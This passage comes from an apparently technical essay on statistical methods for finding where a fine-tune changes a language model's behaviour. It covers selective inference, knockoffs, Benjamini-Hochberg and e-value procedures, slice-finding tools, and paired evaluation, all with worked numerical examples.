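An ordinary confidence interval would be too optimistic about these attributes, because the lasso keeps only those with large estimated gaps. Suppose an estimated gap has a standard error of 10 points and the lasso keeps an attribute only if its estimated gap is above 15 points in either direction. If the true gap is zero, an estimate of 22 points or more in either direction occurs about 3% of the time overall, but about 21% of the time among attributes the lasso has kept. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare each estimate only with the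 estimates that would have led the lasso to make the same selection.

Their intervals limit the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their target. The target is the attribute's weight in the best linear description of the effect using only the selected attributes. Suppose the lasso keeps "the user is a nurse" and drops "mentions medication". If nurses mention medication more often than other users, the weight for nurses includes some of the difference associated with mentioning medication. An interval for that weight can correctly exclude zero even if being a nurse changes nothing by itself. Keeping the false coverage rate at 5% therefore doesn't limit false modifiers under the conditional definition.

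The method can still shorten a list considerably. Zhao and colleagues studied how the effect of being overweight on a marker of inflammation varied among 9,677 American adults. Testing attributes one at a time flagged gender, age, widowhood, arthritis and past heart attacks, the last three probably because they are correlated with age. The lasso kept gender, age, stroke and gout, but only gender and age were significant after the correction.

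In simulations with 1,000 observations and 500 attributes, the false coverage rate stayed near 5% when treatment was random and was often much higher when it was not. This is encouraging for a company that assigns users at random. But the noise estimate came from a regression on all the attributes at once, which is impossible with 200 users and 500 attributes. An evaluator in that position would need another noise estimate, and the intervals would depend on its accuracy.

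Zhao and colleagues' method also needs an accurate propensity score, even if its outcome model is right. *Doubly Robust Adaptive LASSO for Effect Modifier Discovery* (Bahamyirou, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2020) uses pseudo-outcomes, so its estimates are consistent without an accurate propensity score if the outcome model is right. It selects attributes with the adaptive lasso, which penalizes attributes more heavily if they had small coefficients in a preliminary regression.

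With four candidate attributes and at least 1,000 observations, the false coverage rate was between 2% and 7%, even when one of the two fitted models was wrong. Adding 50 irrelevant attributes raised it to about 15%. The adaptive lasso kept a typical irrelevant attribute in about 14% of the datasets, which implies roughly seven false attributes per dataset alongside the two real ones, before the intervals screened any out. The preliminary regression is again an ordinary one, so it too needs more users than attributes.

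### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of an attribute that serves as a control. Barber and Candès introduced the idea in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2015). An evaluator with 500 attributes would make 500 knockoffs, give all 1,000 columns to the same algorithm, and check whether each real attribute comes out more important than its copy. Knockoffs do not require p-values. *PLSKO*, which proposes a knockoff generator for biological data, explains that p-values are hard to calculate correctly for complicated models.

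The evaluator must make the copies without using the scores, and swapping any attribute with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all 1,000 columns unchanged. Shuffling a column to make its copy would break the second condition, because the shuffled values of "the user is a nurse" would no longer be correlated with mentions of medication.

If an attribute is irrelevant once the others are known, it is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of copies that win by a wide margin therefore indicates how many irrelevant attributes have won by a wide margin. Let $W_j$ be the importance of attribute $j$ minus the importance of its copy. For an FDR target $\alpha$, the evaluator finds the smallest margin $t$ for which

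$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le \alpha$$

and reports the attributes that win by at least $t$. If 30 attributes win by that much and two copies do, the ratio is 3/30, which meets a target of 10%.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, a non-empty list must have at least $1/\alpha$ attributes. With a target of 10%, the evaluator reports at least ten attributes or none, however strong the evidence for a few of them. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (Fischer and Sechidis, 2025) reports simulations with three relevant variables and a target of 20%. The standard procedure found nothing in 1,490 of 2,000 datasets. The paper's alternative lets the analyst relax the target after seeing the data. In those 1,490 datasets, it reported 3.27 variables on average, at an average target of 31%. It guarantees that the actual share of false findings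 divided by the chosen target averages at most 1, which is a slightly different guarantee from ordinary FDR control.

The 2015 version of knockoffs assumes a linear model with normally distributed errors and at least two observations per attribute. *Panning for gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to high-dimensional data and non-linear relationships, but the analyst must know the distribution of the attributes well enough to make valid copies. As with PermuCATE, ungraded prompts can help estimate that distribution, and *Sequential knockoffs for continuous and categorical predictors* (Kormaksson, Kelly and colleagues) provides an algorithm that handles categories. Attributes that mark nearly the same prompts remain a problem, because a valid copy of either one must also mark nearly the same prompts, and the real attribute can then hardly score higher than its copy.

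The usual knockoff guarantee covers only attributes that have no bearing on the response, which complicates the search for effect modifiers. An attribute that only predicts the score can change the spread of the pseudo-outcomes without changing their average, so knockoffs could correctly flag it as related to the response even though it does not modify the effect. *Using knockoffs for controlled predictive biomarker identification* (2021) develops importance statistics for randomised trials that are meant to select modifiers rather than mere predictors.

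### The claim to be first

Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi claim too much when they write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first method for discovering effect modifiers with error control. The 2021 work on knockoffs came earlier, and Boileau and colleagues had already combined their slopes with BH. Xie, Chen and Shi (2018), in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, had used both BH and knockoffs on randomised tests of product changes at Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

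The Snap tests are also the closest precedent for a company that compares two language models on live users. Xie and colleagues computed a simple pseudo-outcome for each user, without an outcome model, and looked for countries where the effect differed from the average. In one test with an FDR target of 20%, BH and knockoffs selected almost the same countries. The effects in English-speaking countries were very different from those elsewhere, and the team realised that a new layout favoured content in other languages while suppressing good content in English.

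The same paper's narrower claim, that earlier methods gave no finite-sample bound on the expected number of false modifiers, is easier to defend. Boileau and colleagues' guarantee is asymptotic, because their p-values become accurate only as the number of users grows. The knockoff method at Snap comes closer. It has a finite-sample bound on the FDR, but only if the effect is linear, the errors are normal and there are at least two users per attribute. Pseudo-outcomes computed from yes/no scores are never normal, although Xie and colleagues found that the FDR stayed under control in simulations with non-normal data. Causal stability selection doesn't need those conditions, but it relies on an assumption about how often the selector picks irrelevant attributes.

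Lowering the p-value cutoff is simpler if an evaluator only wants to limit the expected number of false findings. With 500 attributes, a cutoff of 0.002 instead of 0.05 reduces the limit from 25 to one, as long as each p-value is valid.

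## Fourth view: fix the list of attributes in advance and confirm on fresh prompts

Boileau and colleagues had no second group of patients on whom to check their 220 genes. New prompts are much easier to get than new patients, so an evaluator of language models can usually run such a check and use a simpler method. The evaluator lists the attributes before looking at any scores, compares the fine-tune's effect inside and outside each slice, and then repeats the comparison on fresh prompts for the few attributes that stand out.

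The second round helps because it involves few tests. With 500 attributes and a 10% target, the BH cutoff for a single finding is 0.0002, and the medication gap would have to be about 34 points to meet it. The cutoff rises to 0.01 if ten attributes reach the second round, and no correction is needed if medication is the only one. The evaluator can also choose the mix of prompts. With 100 fresh prompts that mention medication and 100 that don't, the standard error of the gap falls from about 9 points to about 7, and a gap of about 14 points is enough for a p-value of 0.05.

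The evaluator can choose those ten attributes with a lasso, a double-robust slope or a hunch, and the second test is still valid provided the choice didn't use the fresh prompts. A better first round finds more real modifiers, but a bad one can't make the second round's p-values wrong. The fresh prompts have to resemble the originals. If the evaluator writes the medication prompts personally and takes the others from a public dataset, a difference in results between the two groups may come from the writing rather than the topic.

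Fresh prompts also require more new responses than old ones. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who picks the best of several models on a fixed set of questions, trains it further, and wants to know whether the update helped. An old question needs one new response, because the developer already has the original model's answer, while a fresh question needs two. With 256 new responses, the developer can compare the models on 256 old questions or 128 fresh ones. Chen and Li prove that reusing the old questions keeps the rate of false claims of improvement at the intended level, as long as the developer fixed the training recipe without looking at those questions. The chosen model was probably a little lucky on them, which makes the update look worse than it is.

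That bias protects someone who wants to approve an update, but it gives false alarms to someone looking for harm, because slices where the original model scored well by chance will look like slices that the fine-tune damaged. If the evaluator picked a slice because its gap was large, measuring the gap on the same prompts will exaggerate it further.

### From one model's errors to the difference between two

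The two main studies of this approach each examine a single model. Repantis and colleagues ask where a model's errors concentrate, and Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, ask what a model tends to do. Neither study compares a model with its fine-tuned version, so using their methods to make that comparison is a proposal.

Repantis and colleagues measure an attribute's "lift", the error rate inside the slice minus the error rate outside it. An evaluator can make one small change, replacing each error with the prompt's change in score, $Y(1) - Y(0)$. The same subtraction then gives the slope that Boileau and colleagues test. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) suggested this substitution in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* as a way to decide whether a newly trained model is safe to release. They propose treating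 the old and new models as one, whose loss is the new model's loss minus the old one's. They then return to the single-model problem because the extension changes nothing fundamental.

The p-value calculation does change. Repantis and colleagues calculate exact p-values by counting how many errors could fall into a random group of a given size, which works only if each example is either right or wrong. A change in score has three possible values, so the evaluator would instead shuffle the labels thousands of times, as was done for medication's p-value of 0.04.

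### Decoys made by shuffling

Repantis and colleagues call their procedure JANUS. In their main test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had to find a renewal code in a document full of tables. The list had ten yes/no attributes: five basic ones, such as whether the answer took three table lookups instead of one, and five combinations of them. The procedure

1. splits the 160 questions at random into a discovery half and a holdout half;
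2. computes each attribute's lift on the discovery half;
3. makes 200 decoys, each by picking an attribute at random and shuffling its yes/no values among the questions;
4. sets a threshold for the size of the lift, using the decoys;
5. reports an attribute that reached the threshold only if, on the holdout half, its lift has the same sign and is at least 10 points.

A decoy marks as many questions as the attribute it came from, but it marks them at random, so any lift it has is due to chance. Let $L$ be the number of real attributes and $K$ the number of decoys. If $R(t)$ real attributes and $D(t)$ decoys have a lift of at least $t$ in either direction, the estimated share of false discoveries is

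$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(t)}{\max\{1, R(t)\}}.$$

The numerator scales the number of passing decoys to the number of real attributes. JANUS uses the smallest threshold that keeps the ratio at or below 10%. For example, with ten attributes and 200 decoys, six attributes can pass if no more than 12 decoys do, because 12 × 10/200 = 0.6, which is 10% of six.

The model answered 102 of the 160 questions correctly, and six attributes passed both stages:

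| Attribute | Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Three lookups, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Three lookups, indirect question, confusing rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Three lookups, confusing rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Three lookups, tables run together as text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
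| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five are one finding, since all of them involve three lookups. JANUS looks at attributes one at a time, so it uses the marginal definition of a pattern and reports the attribute that matters along with others that tend to occur with it. Repantis and colleagues had built the three-lookup difficulty into the questions. Recovering that difficulty shows that the procedure can find a very large pattern.

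They then tried two public benchmarks where nobody knew the true patterns. The model correctly answered 84 of 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 from LongBench v2, which tests reading of long documents. None of the seven eligible attributes for MuSiQue or the 41 for LongBench v2 got past the discovery stage.

BH with a target of 10%, applied to ordinary permutation p-values, selected the same six attributes in the first test and again none on the benchmarks. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 selected only four of the six. When six of ten attributes pass, the BH cutoff is 0.06, so BH can be more lenient than the uncorrected cutoff. Repantis and colleagues accept that decoys had no advantage over standard testing here.

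### False reports and missed patterns

To count false reports, they shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, which breaks any link between attributes and errors. Every report is then false, so the FDR equals the chance of reporting anything.

| Test | BH, discovery | BH, after holdout | JANUS, discovery | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal codes | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
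| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it had 41 attributes and only 100 decoys. Each decoy therefore counts as 0.41 false discoveries, so one attribute can pass alone only if its lift exceeds every decoy's. If all 141 lifts were independent and due to chance, the largest would belong to a real attribute 41/141, or 29%, of the time. The measured rate of false discoveries was somewhat lower, about 23%, probably because the real attributes overlap. Using 1,000 decoys cut it to about 10%, and cut the rate after the holdout check from about 8% to 4%.

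By the same reasoning, an evaluator with 500 independent attributes and 100 decoys would get a false discovery at the first stage about 83% of the time. Making thousands of decoys takes little compute because they need no new responses from the model, but calculating p-values and applying BH also takes little. I see no reason for an evaluator with a fixed list of yes/no attributes to prefer decoys.

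The holdout check reduced false reports for both methods, and it can also show that a lift was exaggerated. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2 with 34 attributes, questions dense in named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than the others in the discovery half. The p-value was 0.008 before BH adjustment and 0.28 after. In the holdout half, the difference was 5 points.

These audits were too small to find moderate patterns. In simulations with the sample sizes of the renewal-code test, where one attribute raised a 40% error rate by 10 points, JANUS confirmed that attribute 3.3% of the time. With a 15-point rise, it did so 8.7% of the time. Reaching about 80% power required a difference of 36 to 37 points in the renewal-code and MuSiQue designs and 46 to 47 points in the LongBench v2 design. The empty results on the benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model's errors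 have no pattern, and an audit of this size would usually miss a 20-point gap like the one for medication.

Part of the trouble is the requirement of a 10-point lift on the holdout half. Let $c$ be that minimum, $\delta$ the true difference, $p_0$ the error rate outside the slice and $\pi$ the share of examples inside it. For a chosen probability of passing, with $z$ the matching normal quantile (0.84 for 80%), the holdout set needs roughly

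$$n \ge \frac{z^2}{(\delta - c)^2}\left[\frac{(p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)}{\pi} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

examples. With an error rate of 40% outside the slice and half the examples inside it, a true difference of 20 points needs about 68 examples, and a difference of 15 points needs about 276. Lowering the minimum to 5 points would bring the second number down to about 69. A true difference of exactly 10 points passes only about half the time, however many examples the evaluator collects.

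The minimum is a judgement about which differences are worth reporting, and passing it does not show that a difference is statistically significant. Repantis and colleagues warn that even a list from BH may lose its FDR guarantee once an analyst filters it by such a minimum. An evaluator who wants the guarantee should calculate new p-values from the fresh prompts alone and apply BH to those.

### Where the candidates come from

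JANUS takes the list of attributes as given, but slice-finding tools can draw one up. SliceFinder, built by Chung and colleagues, starts with slices defined by one condition, such as "the prompt is in Korean". It sets aside slices whose loss differs too little from the rest and tests the others with a $t$-test that allows for unequal variances. Slices that pass go on the list, and those that fail get a second condition, then a third, until the tool has as many slices as the user asked for. A decision tree is faster, but it splits the data into groups that don't overlap, so it can miss one of two overlapping problem slices.

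SliceFinder limits false discoveries with alpha-investing. The search starts with a set amount of allowed error. Each test uses up some of it, and each discovery restores some. This rule works even when the number of slices to be tested is unknown, whereas BH can be applied only once all the p-values are available. Alpha-investing limits the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries, which is close to the FDR but not identical.

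Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, drop the tests and rank slices by a score. If $\bar e_S$ is the average error in slice $S$, $\bar e$ the average over all $n$ examples and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1, the score is

$$w\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-w)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right).$$

The first part raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for a small slice. A slice can't contain more examples or more total error than the broader slices it belongs to, so the tool can rule out whole families of slices without checking them and still be certain to find the highest scores in the sample. Those scores may not hold up on new data. Five hundred yes/no attributes define about 166 million slices with three conditions, and the worst of them will look very bad by chance.

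Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because SliceLine returns a short list of fairly large slices, by default with at least 32 examples each, and a person inspects them. I think inspection is a weak safeguard, because it is easy to invent a plausible story for almost any slice. When Repantis and colleagues ran SliceLine on their LongBench v2 questions, it returned a slice defined by three conditions with an error rate of 93%, against 51% overall. JANUS confirmed none of the single attributes on those questions, but it did not test that combination, so nobody knows whether the slice is a false discovery.

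SliceLine also needs adapting before it can compare two models, because it requires non-negative errors and divides by their average. Changes in score can be negative, and their average may be close to zero. SliceFinder's $t$-test can handle negative values. To use SliceLine, an evaluator could give a prompt a 1 if the fine-tune spoiled the response and a 0 otherwise. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes the search with errors coded as 0 or 1. But this coding ignores repairs, so a slice with many spoiled and many repaired responses would look damaged. In the running example, the fine-tune spoiled 22.5% of responses on medication prompts and 12.5% overall. With equal weights the slice scores −1.6, and SliceLine would leave it out, since a slice with a fifth of the prompts needs more than five times the average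 error rate to score above zero.

Newer tools can also create the attributes. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label every example by any criterion the evaluator writes, so the evaluator can test "the user sounds frightened" even if the data has no column for it. *HiBug2* (2025) starts with a set of attributes, each with several possible tags, and lists the tag combinations that enough examples share.

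### Attributes proposed after seeing the results

If we show a language model the responses that a fine-tune spoiled and ask what they have in common, its answer may be a useful lead, but we need different prompts to test it.

Suppose the language model reads ten of the 25 prompts with spoiled responses and notices that all ten mention a family member. Ten other prompts in the set of 200 also mention one, and they score no better or worse than the rest. The average effect in this slice of 20 is about −47 points, against +6 elsewhere. An ordinary test gives a p-value of roughly 0.00001, low enough to pass BH among 500 attributes, even though mentioning a family member has nothing to do with the fine-tune's effect. The test assumes that the label was chosen without regard to the scores, but the language model found this one by reading prompts picked because of their scores. BH can't correct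 for this, because its threshold depends on how many attributes the search considered, and a language model passes over thousands of possible descriptions without reporting them before it settles on one.

On fresh prompts, the expected gap would be zero. Repantis and colleagues therefore require any errors used to propose attributes to come from outside both halves of the audit. Fixing an attribute in advance includes fixing its definition. For question length, they defined a yes/no attribute by splitting at the median of the discovery half, which depends on the questions but not the errors. Trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the largest gap would be another search.

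### Evidence that accumulates during a search

An evaluator may want to test a hunch on a few fresh prompts, then drop it, test it further or try a related one. Ordinary p-values are poorly suited to this, because checking the result after each batch and stopping when it is significant increases the chance of a false finding. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind use e-values instead.

An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. They compare it to the result of a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, and the e-value is the money left afterwards. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets make no profit on average, so a large sum is evidence against it. To turn a p-value into an e-value, the analyst picks a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 beforehand and computes

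$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}.$$

With $\kappa = \tfrac12$, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, a p-value of 0.25 becomes 1, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. The gambler can stake all the winnings on the next batch, so the e-values from successive batches multiply. Two batches with p-values of 0.01 give 25, and a third with a p-value of 1 reduces that to 12.5. The product is still an e-value, even if the evaluator decided after each batch whether to continue.

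The e-BH rule does for e-values what BH does for p-values. With $K$ attributes and a target of $\alpha$, the evaluator finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and reports the attributes with the $k$ largest. With 500 attributes and a target of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 5,000, and ten findings need 500 each.

The proof bounds the false share of the reported attributes. If the evaluator reports $R$ attributes, each has an e-value $e$ of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so each one that is not a modifier adds $1/R \le \alpha e/K$ to the false share. The false share is therefore at most $\alpha/K$ times the sum of the e-values of all attributes that are not modifiers. There are at most $K$ of those, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most $\alpha$. Expectations add whether or not the attributes are related,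 so this guarantee, unlike BH's usual one, holds for any overlap among them.

The drawback is a stricter cutoff. With $\kappa = \tfrac12$, a single p-value must be as small as 0.00000001 to convert to an e-value of 5,000. Even with the best choice of $\kappa$, it must be about 0.000006, while 0.0002 is small enough for BH. A "boosted" version, which Madras and colleagues use, narrows this gap when the analyst knows how the e-values behave under the null hypothesis.

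### Letting a language model search

Madras and colleagues first measured how reliably language models find patterns in another model's behaviour without a statistical test. One model, the investigator, questioned another, the target, and reported what it found. In two text tasks, the investigator looked for dishes for which the target wrote longer recipes in French than in English, and for situations in which the target answered without hedging. In three more tasks, the targets were image generators, and the investigator checked, for example, whether they drew cats of one colour too often. The investigators and targets included Gemini, GPT and Claude models.

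The researchers had no list of true patterns, so they tried to replicate each reported one with 100 new queries and estimated the FDR from the results. The uncorrected searches had FDRs of 0.4 to 0.95, averaged over the tasks. When a Gemini investigator asked a Gemini target to describe its own recipes, it reported 7.5 patterns per run, of which one replicated.

They then spent half of each query budget on the search and half on testing its proposals with fresh queries and e-BH. This lowered the FDR to around the 10% target, although it stayed above target in some image tasks, perhaps because some proposals were too vague to test properly. True discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same budget.

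Some of that loss comes from having to set $K$ in advance. The proof treats $K$ as a constant, and nobody knows at the start how many ideas an investigator will have. If the evaluator allows for 500 and the search tests 50, every e-value has to be ten times larger than necessary. The DISCO method, which Madras and colleagues propose, lets the evaluator use the number actually tested. In each round, the method

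1. chooses a new hypothesis or one that needs more evidence;
2. sends the target model a fresh batch of queries and computes a p-value;
3. converts it to an e-value and multiplies it into the running total for that hypothesis;
4. stops testing the hypothesis once its total reaches a fixed cap (50 in the experiments) or after a fixed number of batches (three).

When the budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH to the totals. In the basic version, the part of the system that chooses hypotheses receives only the earlier hypotheses, how often each was tested, and a coarse range for each total, not the target's responses. Without this restriction, the number of hypotheses could depend on lucky results for false hypotheses, and the proof would fail.

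The restriction doesn't fully preserve the original guarantee. The limit on the FDR now includes a term for the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the cap, which the evaluator can offset with a stricter target in the last step. In the experiments, Madras and colleagues used a version of this limit computed after each run, which they expect to hold about 97% of the time. They also assume that each response depends only on its own prompt and that the p-values have a known distribution under the null hypothesis. The evaluator can meet the second condition by adding some randomness to the p-values or, in some cases, by giving every test the same form.

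With a target FDR of 10%, DISCO made about 7.1 verified discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A version of e-BH that also tested during the search, but fixed $K$ in advance, made 4.4 and 4.1. The estimated FDR was about 1% or less for both methods. A cruder rule that reports any hypothesis whose total exceeds 10 did about as well as DISCO, with 7.9 and 5.9 verified discoveries and a similar FDR. But that rule has no FDR guarantee, and its FDR exceeded the target in a simulated search where real patterns were rare. DISCO's advantage over this rule is therefore the guarantee, which matters most when nearly all the hypotheses are false.

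Replacing French and English with the fine-tuned and original models would turn the recipe task into a search for prompts on which the fine-tune lowers the score. Each query would be a fresh prompt sent to both models. To find effect modifiers, each test would also have to include prompts outside the slice, because a fine-tune that does equal harm everywhere lowers the score in every slice. The verification in these experiments used fresh queries written in the same way as those in the search, and Madras and colleagues caution that a pattern may not hold beyond the prompt set-up where it was found.

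### Studies of models that someone has changed

The nearest published work, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), compares a model with a modified copy. It sorts prompts into clusters by topic and has both models answer all of them. For each cluster, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes how the two models differ. A second language model, which isn't shown which model produced each response, then uses the proposal to score responses to held-out prompts from the cluster. The difference counts as validated if the scores separate the two models well enough to pass the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure at 5%.

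One of the modified models was given "unlearning", extra training meant to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 proposed differences passed. On prompts about real people and other entities, about 10 of 50 passed, mostly because the modified model left answers incomplete or got facts wrong. Training a model on another model's reasoning changes it much more, and about 108 of the 135 differences passed for a model trained that way.

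Each test in the unlearning result compares the models within one cluster, so it cannot show whether they differ more there than elsewhere. Reading the result as ten affected topics and forty unaffected ones would therefore be a mistake, because a difference in significance does not establish a difference in effect. The ten validated descriptions also told the models apart in other clusters, though slightly less well. A response from one model outranked a response from the other 55% of the time in those clusters, compared with 59% in the cluster where the description originated. An evaluator could use the same pipeline to look for modifiers by testing whether the models differ more in one cluster than in the others.

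Held-out prompts can confirm a difference between models only if they elicit it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 1,000 prompts from real users and checked the proposed differences on 500 more. One model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The search found that it gave dangerous advice, and that description pointed to the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the held-out prompts, or about 17. Another model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither of the two search methods found this, because the model almost never stated the assumption on those prompts, and another 500 from the same source would probably have missed it too. Kempf and colleagues conclude that such methods have not been tested rigorously enough to rely on them alone for a safety audit.

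## Is double robustness needed when both models answer every prompt?

Double robustness is not needed here. Double-robust estimation makes up for unobserved scores, but in a paired evaluation the evaluator observes both models' scores on every prompt. The plain difference $D = Y(1) - Y(0)$ averages to the CATE by definition, so the evaluator needs no pseudo-outcome, outcome model or propensity score.

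All the earlier methods can use these differences in place of pseudo-outcomes. In the procedure of Hines and colleagues, the evaluator skips the ten rounds of fitting in the first step and starts by regressing $D$ on the attributes. With causal stability selection, the evaluator can run the lasso on observed differences instead of predicted effects. Even with pairing, leave-one-out importance still requires an accurate regression on 500 attributes from 200 prompts, an importance of zero is still hard to test, and the evaluator still has to correct for running 500 tests.

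An evaluator who fits one regression to all 400 scores has to include a term for each prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. A regression with a term for the subject but none for the question gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding the question term lowered it to 1.30, almost the same as the 1.28 from plain paired differences.

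Scores can also be missing in a paired evaluation. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, on 1,200 harmful prompts. They got a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%, although a model that never finishes has not refused. The evaluator could estimate each prompt's chance of getting an answer and use it as a propensity score. A simpler option is to decide beforehand that a missing answer scores 0, so that every prompt has a difference between the two models' scores.

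### What pairing gains

In the group from the earlier example, the fine-tuned model responds acceptably 80% of the time and the original 50%, so their scores have variances of 0.16 and 0.25. If the scores are independent given the attributes, their difference has a variance of 0.41. In a coin-flip test, the pseudo-outcome has a variance of 0.82 even when the outcome model is perfect.

Pairing therefore halves the variance per prompt but uses two responses per prompt. A coin-flip test with 400 users and a paired evaluation with 200 prompts both collect 400 responses and are equally precise. Pairing is better when prompts are scarcer than responses, as they usually are when experts have to write them, or when the two models tend to succeed on the same prompts.

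The variance of the difference between the two scores is $0.41 - 2c$, where $c$ is their covariance. It falls to 0.21 if the fine-tune repairs 30% of responses and spoils none, and rises to 0.61 if it repairs 50% and spoils 20%, although the average effect is the same. The variance under coin-flip assignment is 0.82 in both cases, because each user is scored under only one model.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two equally accurate models, that means a correlation of about 0.5. Wang's data come only from tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and safety fine-tuning could behave differently. If a model that used to answer everything starts refusing nearly everything,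 its scores rise on harmful prompts and fall on harmless ones, so across a mixed set the scores before and after fine-tuning are negatively correlated. Recording whether each prompt is harmful and adjusting for it removes the variance that comes from these opposite changes.

Latif and colleagues also made VibeThinker-3B safer with their own fine-tune, and had both versions answer each of 200 new harmful prompts eight times. Half the prompts came from the benchmark AILuminate and half from SORRY-Bench.

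| Source of prompts | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 8.3% | 4.6% | −3.6 (−5.8 to −1.6) |
| SORRY-Bench | 22.6% | 15.3% | −7.4 (−11.0 to −3.9) |

The drop in unsafe responses was about twice as large on SORRY-Bench as on AILuminate, a difference of 3.8 points. Latif and colleagues did not test this difference, but their published intervals suggest a standard error of about 2.1 and a p-value of roughly 0.07. In relative terms, the drop was larger on AILuminate, at about 43% compared with 33% on SORRY-Bench. All 200 prompts were harmful, so they could not show whether the fine-tune harmed people with harmless requests.

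Free software can do most of the arithmetic. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library with paired tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and the option of comparing models separately within each slice of a benchmark. The library's paired permutation test randomly flips the signs of the differences between the models' scores, which tests whether the fine-tune has any effect in a slice, but not whether the effect differs between slices. To find modifiers, the evaluator has to test the latter by shuffling the slice labels instead. The library's unpaired test does this if the evaluator enters the differences inside the slice as one model's scores and those outside it as the other's.

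Standard errors need more care when prompts are related. The 2,500 questions in the MGSM benchmark are 250 questions, each in ten languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error of a model's average score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For an attribute that all translations of a question share, such as topic, ignoring the grouping makes a gap look more certain than it is. For a gap between languages, ignoring it usually makes the gap look less certain than it is. To compare English and Korean, the evaluator can subtract the fine-tune's effect on the English version of each question from its effect on the Korean version, which cancels whatever the two versions have in common.

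### Several responses to each prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt acceptably once and unacceptably the next time. If each model answers $K$ times and the evaluator averages the scores, the variance of a prompt's difference is

$$\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}{K}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effect across prompts, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the variances of each model's repeated scores on one prompt, averaged over prompts. Extra responses per prompt reduce only the part that depends on $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$.

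Random variation between responses to the same prompt can be large. Latif and colleagues twice measured the effect of a second fine-tuning method, GRPO, using one response per prompt. The first run showed 3.0 points more unsafe responses than the original model, and the second showed 5.5 points fewer. With eight responses per prompt, the difference was 0.2 points fewer. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) puts the reliability of a single response at 0.48 for measuring how much better or worse a model does on one prompt than its overall record would suggest, which means about half of the apparent variation is chance.

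If the same were true of the 200 prompts in the running example, ten responses from each model would cut the standard error of the medication gap from about 9 points to 6.7. A 20-point gap would then have a p-value of about 0.003 instead of 0.04, still well above the 0.0002 threshold for a single finding among 500 attributes. More responses per prompt could never bring the standard error below 6.4 points. Collecting the same 4,000 responses from 2,000 different prompts, one from each model, would bring it down to about 3 points, so repeating prompts makes sense only when new ones are hard to get.

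The gain is sometimes larger. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one response per question. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing with many responses per question reduces it to between 2 and 4. Miller's own example is more modest. With 198 questions, going from one response to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (Miller sets $\omega^2$ at 1/9, but the stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, and the two figures should be about 12.9 and 6.8.)

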